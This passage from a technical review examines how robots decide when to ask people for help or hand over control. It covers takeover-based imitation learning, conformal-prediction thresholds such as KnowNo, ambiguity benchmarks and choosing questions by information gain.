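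The methods that only asked got seven situations right instead of nine because the requested medicine was out of view in the remaining two. Asking can't add an option the robot has never seen. In one of these trials, the robot asked about a visible box, the person said yes, and the robot selected the wrong medicine.

Liu and Yang ran each method only once in each situation, so the totals illustrate the methods more than they measure their performance. The robot needed 16 new views to find the right volume of the book, while each of the asking methods needed only one question. The system doesn't explicitly account for the time or effort that looking and asking take. With a person standing next to the robot, one question would probably have been better than 16 camera movements, but if the person had left the room, looking might have been better.

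### Takeovers as a way of teaching

If the robot knows what the person wants but can't do it, more information about the goal won't help. Handing control to the person gets the task done and shows the robot what it should have done. Researchers developed the basic methods between about 2011 and 2021, using much less capable robots than today's.

They were trying to solve a problem with copying demonstrations. A robot that makes a small mistake ends up in a situation slightly different from any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors build up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger algorithm (2011) addresses this by collecting advice in the situations that the robot actually gets into:

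1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. At each step, toss a weighted coin to decide whether to carry out the expert's action or the robot's.
3. Record what the expert would have done at each step, even if the robot did something else.
4. Add these records to the training data, train the policy again, and give the robot a larger share of control in the next round.

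Supplying a learning robot with the right actions is hard on human experts. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that they have to do this for every situation, and that they may give different answers for the same situation because people also act on what they remember. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add that a driver whose steering wheel works only some of the time will experience this as a delay and may overcorrect. If the robot carries out all of the actions, the driver gets no feedback on their steering.

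HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the person decide when to take over. The robot car drives itself until the expert sees it getting into trouble. The expert then has full control until the car is safe, and only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the training data. The system also records how much the robot's networks disagreed at each takeover, and uses the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above this threshold as in those below it. People's takeovers can therefore help a robot recognise where it is likely to fail.

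Kelly and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In about a kilometre of driving, a policy trained by copying alone had one collision and left the road six times. A policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on the road. The researchers warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions.

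### Letting the robot request the takeover

One person can't watch many robots at once, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes the robot responsible for asking a human to take over, within a limit the supervisor sets.

The first is novelty, N(s): how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about situation *s*, much as in Gandhi and colleagues' test for unfamiliar situations. The other is risk, R(s), which is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from *s*, with later success counting for less. Risk is needed because a robot can be in a familiar situation and still be likely to fail, as when it has to fit a ring over a peg. The rules are

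$$\text{request a takeover if } N(s) > n \ \text{ or } \ R(s) > r_1$$

$$\text{return control if } \lVert \pi_{\text{robot}}(s) - \pi_{\text{human}}(s)\rVert^2 < d \ \text{ and } \ R(s) < r_2$$

The robot gets control back only when it would do nearly the same as the person and its risk is low. Because r₂ is lower than r₁, control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

The supervisor sets only the budget, for example 1% of time steps. The algorithm then chooses the novelty threshold *n* and the risk threshold r₁ so that 1% of the situations the robot has encountered exceed each one. It sets r₂ to the median risk and *d* to the average difference between the robot's actions and the person's. Because the budget applies to novelty and risk separately, the total can exceed it. In the ring experiment, the robot switched to human control at 1.15% of steps because of novelty and at 0.79% because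 of risk, almost 2% in total.

That experiment took place in simulation and started with 30 demonstrations. In two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action would differ greatly from the person's.

| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Successes without help, out of 100 | Human actions per successful training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Nobody | 24 | – |
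| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 | 43.6 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were at least as informative as takeovers chosen by an expert. But ThriftyDAgger received about twice as many human actions per successful attempt as HG-DAgger, and some of its advantage may come from this extra teaching. The amount of teaching can't explain the whole advantage, because the copying method also got extra demonstrations and succeeded only 24 times. ThriftyDAgger's score fell to 49 when either novelty or risk was removed. It succeeded in all 20 attempts when it could request help after training.

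A study with ten people tested whether ThriftyDAgger saves attention. Each person supervised three simulated robots and, with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, played a card-matching game at the same time. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and people found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, people watched the robots the whole time instead of playing, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. The results were closer on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10.

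### Who notices the trouble

Human gating works only if someone is watching constantly and can react in time. Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise danger. Few people will watch a household robot as closely as a safety driver watches an experimental car.

Even people who know that something is wrong may not speak up. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a puzzle with a robot arm that fetched pieces for them. The researchers had hidden one piece so that everyone would need help, which participants could get by saying "need help". On average, they took 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed help. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. Many later said they had worried about bothering the helper or looking incompetent.

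This evidence about robots is indirect, because the helper was a person in another room and participants needed help with their own task, not with a robot's mistake. In interviews, 17 of them said they wouldn't feel the same reluctance with a robot helper, so they might correct a robot sooner. But people don't always act as they expect to, and the delays show that silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

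Robot gating doesn't depend on people speaking up, but the robot has to recognise when it is in trouble and judge whether a person could help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to do both, using 134 simulated runs in which robots explored tunnels and people sometimes redirected them. During training, the policy gained a point for each step in which the robot explored new ground and lost a point for each step in which it didn't. It gained between 6 and 11 points for an alert that led to useful help. It lost a point for an alert if the help made no difference, or if nobody responded and the robot managed by itself.

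Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order while checking the objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot gave no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the robot used the learned policy.

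| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more and interrupted people less with the learned policy. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly the robot recovered after an alert or in how much people trusted it. More than a third of the learned policy's alerts still didn't lead to useful help, but this was a much smaller share than with the fixed rule.

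These methods are good at detecting when a robot is stuck, but not when it has misunderstood its instructions. Jiang and colleagues could measure progress by the area explored, and ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of reaching a goal that its designers fixed in advance. A robot that has mistaken the steel bowl for the plastic one may have put bowls in microwaves hundreds of times, so the movement is familiar and will probably succeed. A supervisor could easily miss the mistake too. Jiang and colleagues' participants mostly stepped in when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over old ground, and a robot with the wrong bowl does none of these things. To catch such a mistake, a system has to account for uncertainty about the goal itself, as Whitney and colleagues' does.

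A robot can also combine the two kinds of gating by requesting help when it notices a problem and letting the person step in at any time. Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy did this in 2009. Kelly and colleagues object that when the robot can also trigger the switch, control may pass back and forth too often, as it does in DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's separate threshold for returning control is one way to limit this switching.

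Spoken instructions can replace some joystick control. In *Assistron* (2026), people rearranged objects by talking to a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, and used a joystick when necessary. They spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as they did with a joystick alone.

*Body and Soul* (2026) uses another vision-language model as the supervisor. When the robot gets stuck, the supervising model first rewords the instruction, for example by specifying "the green-handled peeler". The supervising model can take over for a limited time after two confirmed physical failures at the same step, such as two missed grasps, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object. Repeated rewording alone never leads to a takeover. This order of escalation is sensible, but the supervising model can recognise a wrong object only if it has interpreted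 the person's order correctly. If both models mistake the steel bowl for the plastic one, the robot will carry on with the wrong bowl.

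## Measuring uncertainty so that the robot asks when it should

To decide whether a question is worth asking, a robot needs a reliable estimate of its chance of being wrong. When a robot plans with a language model, the model assigns a probability to everything it writes, but these probabilities are a poor guide to how often the robot is right.

### Why a model's own confidence is a poor trigger

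A language model writes a plan one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The probability of the whole plan *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens σ:

$$p(y) = \prod_i p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

The probability of a plan, p(y), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length alone lowers it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of five tokens scores 0.59 and a plan of ten scores 0.35. A robot that asks for help when p(y) falls below a cut-off would therefore ask more often about plans that take more words to describe.

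Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The model writes several possible next steps, labels them with letters, and then predicts the letter of the right one. A letter is a single token, so the length of the plan no longer matters.

The probabilities can still be badly calibrated. A system is well calibrated if the options it gives an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B. Ivanova and colleagues found that language models, especially GPT models, tend to put far more probability on one option than on the rest. They link this to earlier evidence that training on human ratings makes models overconfident.

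Having the model reason about its doubts doesn't reliably help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports that in experiments with a Gemini model, step-by-step reasoning often made the model overestimate ambiguity, so the robot asked almost every time. Telling the model how bad mistakes would be isn't enough either. Derner cites one study in which this barely changed how often models held back, and another in which it moved them in the right direction but left them far from the best policy. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change how often an agent acts by tens of percentage points.

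A rule such as "ask if confidence is below 80%" could therefore lead to a few errors with one model and many with another.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples to find out where the threshold should be. Ren and colleagues built it into a system called KnowNo, which works as follows:

1. Collect N example situations like those the robot will meet. For each one, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
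2. A person marks the right option in each example.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each example, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q̂.
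5. In a new situation *x*, keep every option to which the model gives a probability f of at least 1 − q̂:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

6. If this prediction set contains one option, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

Suppose the acceptable error rate is 0.2 and there are nine examples, with nonconformity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.47, 0.62, 0.79 and 0.91. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth-smallest score, 0.79, and the probability threshold is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. Someone says "place the bowl in the microwave", and the model gives 0.44 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to the other options together. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the model had given 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.10 to the metal one, only the plastic bowl would have stayed, and the robot would have gone ahead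 without asking.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option has a probability of at least 0.21 and stays in the set. If the person always picks correctly from the set and the robot can carry out the choice, the robot succeeds at least 80% of the time.

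This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives right answers low probabilities, which lowers the threshold and keeps more options in the set, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced PaLM-2L, their main language model, with GPT-3.5. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate (the share of cases in which the robot asks) rose from 67% to 86%.

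Lower error rates require more examples. With nine examples and an error rate of 5%, the formula selects the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 examples, and 1% requires at least 99.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of examples the designers might have collected. With only nine examples per set, about one set in ten would give a true success rate below 63%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and tightened the threshold slightly so that the target would hold for 99% of possible sets. Labelling took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

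Tasks with several steps need a further change. A robot that is right 80% of the time at each of three independent steps will finish only 51% of its tasks. The steps aren't even independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next, and the counting argument then fails. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right option:

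$$\kappa = 1 - \min_t f(y^t \mid x^t)$$

If the right option meets the threshold at that step, it also does so at every other step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with coloured bowls and blocks. Some orders had an unclear name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others had an unclear number, such as "a few blocks", or an unclear position, such as "next to the green bowl" when the person wanted a particular side. Over 200 trials per method and setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. The other methods missed it by more as the orders became more ambiguous.

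In a hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to the preferences of a simulated person, who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The robot had information about only some of these preferences. The target was 75%. "Simple Set" in the table is a method that treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a chosen level.

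| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the robot's success, but the robot needed help in 92% of trials. Many of these questions were unavoidable because the researchers had withheld preferences. The comparison with Simple Set is more informative about conformal prediction, and it shows a moderate advantage. Ren and colleagues had to search for the setting at which Simple Set made as many planning errors as KnowNo. When they gave it the same target error rate as KnowNo, it asked at 87% of steps. The practical benefit of conformal prediction is that a user can choose an error rate and get roughly that rate.

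When the mobile robot in the office kitchen couldn't ask, it chose an acceptable plan in 62% of scenarios and completed 51% of its tasks. With KnowNo, those figures rose to 87% and 76%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose a household robot with an error rate of 15% receives 1,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous to get wrong. The guarantee allows about 150 failures, and all 50 dangerous orders could be among them. This could easily happen if dangerous orders are unusual and the model is most overconfident about unusual orders. Designers could calibrate separately on dangerous orders, but for an error rate of 1% they would need at least 99 examples, and the robot would have to recognise which orders are dangerous.

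KnowNo's guarantee doesn't require the robot to ask questions. If one order in ten is ambiguous and the robot gets all the others right, it can guess at every ambiguous one and still keep its error rate below 20%. KnowNo also uses the same threshold whether a bowl is going into a cupboard or a microwave, so it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, which largely determines whether a question is worth asking.

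In a new home, the examples may not match the robot's daily work. A threshold set using examples from an office kitchen is not guaranteed to work for a family that owns enamelled steel bowls. Ren and colleagues suggest that robots could collect examples in the user's own home, with the user stating what they meant. That would solve the problem, but few buyers will want to label 400 situations before they can use the robot.

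KnowNo also relies on a complete description of the scene in words. If the object detector finds a plastic bowl but misses the metal one, the language model may give the plastic bowl nearly all the probability, and the robot will act without asking. The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot's skills work. In the kitchen test, a sizeable share of the failures happened after planning.

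### Tests with ambiguous kitchen tasks

Ren and colleagues' scenarios were simple, with one-step orders and about three or four objects. AmbiK, a collection of tasks by Ivanova and colleagues, is harder. Its kitchens contain about 23 objects on average and its plans have about seven steps. It has 1,000 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ by only a few words. For example, "a ceramic mug" in the clear version of a coffee-pouring task becomes "a mug" in the ambiguous one. Language models wrote the tasks, and people selected and checked them.

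Ivanova and colleagues divide the ambiguous tasks into three types by the knowledge needed to resolve them. Preferences, such as the choice between a glass and a ceramic mug, make up 42%, and here the robot should always ask. Another 42.5% need common sense, such as knowing that bread goes in the toaster. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should mostly resolve common-sense and safety cases without asking.

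They compared five methods. Three of them, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, use conformal prediction. LAP adjusts the model's scores according to whether an action is possible and safe. LofreeCP relies on how often the model repeats an answer, so it doesn't need access to token probabilities. The other two methods are much simpler. In one, the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", and in the other, the robot never asks. The table shows help rates for some of the combinations.

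| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robot | 0% | 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| "Certain" or "uncertain", every model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most combinations of method and language model either never asked or nearly always asked. Those in between were no better at choosing when to ask. LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked slightly less often about preferences than about clear tasks.

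Ivanova and colleagues also counted the pairs in which a method kept more options for the ambiguous version than for the clear one. In their results table, KnowNo did so in 16% to 40% of pairs when the same model wrote and chose the options, and the best combination, LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B, did so in 44%. In their text, the figures are lower, and only LofreeCP reached 10%. These figures deserve some caution, since KnowNo scored 27% with GPT-3.5 even though it never asked a question with that model and so can never have kept more than one option. The help rates are a better guide to how a robot would behave.

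Poor confidence scores can't fully explain the results, because conformal prediction should make up for them by keeping more options. Ivanova and colleagues set a target of 80%, but with GPT-4, KnowNo's prediction sets contained only 9% of the keywords that identified the right action in clear tasks, and 2% in preference tasks. Perhaps the models often failed to write the right option at all, or the keyword check missed it. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original kitchen orders with GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time, close to what its inventors had reported. So the method works under the conditions its inventors designed it for, but AmbiK shows that it won't necessarily work on harder tasks.

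### Newer models and impossible orders

The language models in the AmbiK experiments are several generations old, and two tests from 2026 suggest that handling ambiguity well now matters as much as detecting it. In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026), a planner saw two keyboards and asked which one the person meant, but the simulated user replied "don't know". After at most three rounds of questions, the planner picked one arbitrarily. Newer models were better at noticing physical obstacles. Gemma 3 planned to pour into an upside-down bowl, while Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the problem. *OntoPlan* (2026) reports that its planner usually asked for clarification when an order was impossible, unlike two rivals, but the test included only ten such orders and the rivals had no way to ask.

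Vision-language-action models do much worse. *ConflictVLA-Bench* tested eight of them on 1,413 orders that contradicted themselves, named missing objects, described the scene wrongly or required something physically impossible. Each was an altered version of an order for a task that the models could do. Depending on the model, they still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% to 99.0% when the order was valid. π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, completed the original task in 93.8% of attempts when the order contradicted itself and 95.0% when it was valid.

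A model's failure often didn't mean it had held back. When a model could do the valid task but failed after the order changed, the robot's hand still made on average between 59% and 74% of its usual approach to the original object. Telling the models to check the order first gave mixed results. For π0-FAST, another model from the same family, it reduced completions by 20.8 percentage points under impossible orders but by 38.8 under valid ones, so the extra words seem mainly to have made it worse at the tasks.

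The test was hard for these models because they had learned the original tasks in the same simulated scenes and could output only movements, not verbal objections. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) proposes a test for a model that can output a special marker instead of a movement. In a scene with several blocks, the model passes if it picks up the right one when told "the blue block" but outputs the marker when told only "the block".

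*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) helps explain why these models carry on. With no instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on a set of tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, compared with 5.8% on a set where it didn't. With the proper instruction, it succeeded in over 90% of attempts on both sets. The researchers could also identify the kind of instruction from the network's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. The network therefore encodes the wording, but the wording often has little effect on the robot's actions when the scene suggests a task.

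A robot's movements are a poor measure of its uncertainty about an order. If the network has selected a task from the images, it may produce the same steady movement however strange the order is. A separate system that compares the order with the scene is more likely to detect the problem.

### Setting limits and costs

Several methods build on KnowNo, including introspective planning, which Liang, Zhang and Fisac proposed in 2024. According to Derner, it also uses a conformal prediction set, but the model scores its options using explanations it retrieves from a store. For the bowls, a helpful explanation might be that the speaker didn't name a bowl and that metal isn't safe in a microwave. If such explanations raise the scores of right answers in the calibration examples, the threshold rises too, and fewer wrong options stay in the set. The robot can then meet the same target with fewer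 questions. The options can also include declining an unsafe task.

Risk-calibrated intent prediction, which Lidard and colleagues published in the same year, limits questions as well as errors. The robot predicts a set of things that the person may want. Its designers choose limits on how often this set may miss the person's real intention and how often the robot may ask for help, then search for a threshold that meets both. This suits a workplace where one person can answer a limited number of questions an hour.

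If too many orders are unclear, no threshold can keep both questions and errors within their limits. Suppose 40% of orders are equally likely to mean either of two bowls, and the robot may ask about only 20% of all orders. It has to guess at the rest of the unclear orders, 20% of the total, and will get half of those wrong, so its error rate can't fall below 10%. If the error limit is lower than that, the designers have to allow more questions or more errors, or find other evidence about what people want.

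The penalties in Derner's system make the threshold for acting depend on what could go wrong. If an order is either clear or ambiguous, the system acts only when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the order is either clear or unsafe, that probability has to be above 18/19, or about 95%.

These rules need accurate probabilities. Derner first considers a vote, in which a language model classifies the same order ten times. The votes are often unanimous, and a unanimous vote is a poor guide to how sure the system should be. If unanimous votes for "clear" were right 80% of the time in the calibration data, the system would never act on one, however obvious the order, because it would need a probability of 83% to act. With two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a system based only on votes never carried out a clear order. Derner therefore combines the vote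 with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the order is, using a formula fitted to examples.

On household orders, this reduced the average penalty to 0.28 per order, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and a planner with no safeguard. It also carried out none of 142 unsafe orders, although a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2%. Derner then tried the same formula, without recalibrating it, on orders for a factory robot and a mobile robot. It did significantly better than the alternatives in 9 of 18 comparisons, down from 18 of 18 for household orders, and was never significantly worse. Each decision takes eleven answers from the language model instead of one. The tests used three small models and judged their decisions in text, so they don't show what a robot would have done afterwards.

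### Telling an unclear order from an impossible task

KnowNo cannot distinguish an unclear instruction from a task that the robot lacks the skill to do. Yuan and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, checks both what the person wants and whether the robot can do it.

The robot's policy proposes ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted result, such as "the cup is in the left bin". The system merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as an option. A vision-language model then scores the options against the instruction, and conformal prediction selects which to keep. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and learns from the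 intervention.

A model that scores these options directly can be misled by what the robot happens to propose. Yuan and colleagues use the order "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole and forget that the speaker may be left-handed. They therefore have the model list the possible intentions θ behind the order ℓ and then judge the options under each one:

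$$P(y \mid \ell) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \ell)$$

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the speaker being right-handed. The right-hand hole then gets 70% and "none of the above" gets 30%, because no proposed movement would suit a left-handed person. In the calibration data, nearly all ambiguous orders had at least 30% on each of the two valid readings.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In simulation, an arm placed a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. In the other task, a real arm put a cup in one of two bins. They used 20 clear and 20 ambiguous orders for each task and a target of 85%. The table shows success rates. Forewarn is an earlier method that also chooses among proposed movements but doesn't calibrate its confidence.

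| Method | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 45% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 65% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| New method, with questions | 60% | 55% | 85% | 65% |
| New method, after learning from interventions | 70% | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| HG-DAgger, after learning from interventions | 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Questions helped mainly when the orders were ambiguous. Forewarn scored 0% in the simulated task mostly because it asked for help unnecessarily. Interventions then added successes that questions could not have produced, because they taught the robot movements it had lacked. The final robot reached the 85% target on average in the cup task but fell short in the simulated task.

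People also intervened less with the new method. In simulation, they intervened during 5.8% of the robot's steps, compared with 20% under HG-DAgger and 27% under EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot requests a takeover when several copies of its policy disagree. With the cup, the figures were 6%, 10% and 16%, in the same order. In another real task, inserting a block into a hole, they were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, however long the person took to answer, which favours a method that asks questions.

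Each cell in the table covers 20 trials, so one trial changes a result by five percentage points. The test orders for the cup came from the same list of sentences as the calibration orders, so the robot never faced unfamiliar wording. Some of the orders labelled ambiguous weren't, such as "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", which tells the robot that either bin will do. The method is meant to keep every suitable option and then ask, so the robot may still ask a person who has just said "any bin" which one to use.

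Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on correct predictions and descriptions. If the predicted image shows the cup standing in the bin when it would actually tip over, the description will be wrong as well. That movement could then be the only option left, and the robot would carry it out without asking.

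## Which question to ask, and how to put it

A robot that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. Suppose someone asks for "my mug" and there are four equally likely mugs on the shelf, two porcelain and two stoneware. The robot could ask "Is it porcelain?" or point at one mug and ask "Is it this one?"

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The usual measure of a question is its information gain, which is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. For a goal *g* and an answer *y*, there are two equivalent ways to calculate it:

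$$I(g;y) = H(g) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(g \mid y) = H(y) - \sum_g P(g)\,H(y \mid g)$$

In the version on the right, H(y) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say, and H(y | g) measures how unsure a person who wants *g* would be about what to say. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

With four equally likely mugs, the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking about porcelain splits the mugs evenly, so a correct answer provides 1 bit, the most any yes/no question can. But many people can't tell porcelain from stoneware. If they answer wrongly 20% of the time, most of that information is lost.

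| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it porcelain?", always answered correctly | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Is it porcelain?", answered wrongly 20% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| "Is it this one?", always answered correctly | 0.81 bits | 0 | 0.81 bits |

Asking whether the mug is porcelain is better than pointing at one only if people get the material wrong less than about 3% of the time. With four mugs, pointing at one after another takes 2.25 questions on average, only slightly more than the two needed when each question halves the options. If people get each halving question wrong 20% of the time, the robot ends up with the right mug in only 64% of cases. Pointing becomes slow when there are many options, though. With 16 mugs, it takes 8.4 questions on average, while halving takes four.

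Like entropy, information gain doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. When some mistakes would be much worse than others, the robot should choose the question that most reduces the expected loss, using the formula for deciding whether to ask at all.

### Asking people to compare two movements

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate how a many-jointed arm should move, or to score a movement numerically. Their system shows a person two movements, asks which is better, and uses the answers to estimate how much the person cares about features such as speed. It chooses each pair to rule out as many of the remaining possibilities as it can. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions this way.

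This criterion, called volume removal, ignores how hard a question is to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To divide the range in half, it may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see. A choice between 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

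Volume removal gives a question the score

$$1 - \sum_y P(y)^2$$

where P(y) is the robot's estimate of how likely each answer is. With two possible answers, the highest score is 0.5, and a question gets it whenever both answers are equally likely. That is true of a question that divides the possibilities cleanly, but also of one that offers two identical movements, because the person can only pick at random. For the mugs, asking about porcelain scores 0.5 however often people get it wrong, and pointing scores 0.375. Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always achieve the maximum. They conclude that the method had worked in practice because computers rarely find the best-scoring question and settle for another one that happens to be more useful.

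Their own system uses information gain, under which identical options are worth nothing. It learned faster than volume removal in four simulated tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially early on. Letting users answer "about equal" helped too. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, a person picks option 1 over option 2 with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + r_2 - r_1}}$$

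where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two options and δ is the smallest difference that the person notices. P(2) has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person who finds both options equally good says so 46% of the time. If one option is better by 3, this falls to 10%. The robot therefore learns something even when the person can't choose.

The user study didn't offer "about equal" as an answer. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 about a real Fetch robot, with 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier than the volume-removal ones in every task. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of those tasks, participants preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information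 gain. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people at home may find such questions harder.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. If each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Planning several questions ahead can't change this, because each answer leaves less to learn from the next. The rule doesn't carry over to questions judged by how much they reduce the harm from mistakes, because two unreliable answers together may change the robot's choice when neither would alone.

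A person's choice between two movements gives the robot at most 1 bit of information, so learning a detailed preference this way takes many questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reduces the number by combining comparisons with demonstrations. A robot can also choose questions aimed at finding the best behaviour rather than learning the whole reward function. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a criterion for choosing such questions.

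### Asking about colour, shape or material

A robot that needs to know which object someone wants can ask about any feature that distinguishes the candidates. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a way to choose the feature. The system uses Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that interprets images, to list each object's colour, size, shape, material, writing and pictures. It then asks about the feature with the highest information gain. If several features tie, it picks the one that people find easiest to remember.

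To find out what people remember, the researchers had 1,200 respondents look at a picture of an object, close the picture and rank the object's features. Respondents ranked writing first for books, drinks and snacks; colour first for cups and rubbish bins; and shape first for soft toys. They generally ranked material and size near the bottom.

The researchers then showed people scenes from a set of 120, each with an ambiguous order and three questions. They measured how often the model picked the right object based on the person's answer, and asked people to rank the questions by how easy they were.

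| How the system chose its question | Right object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked whatever it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one feature itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |
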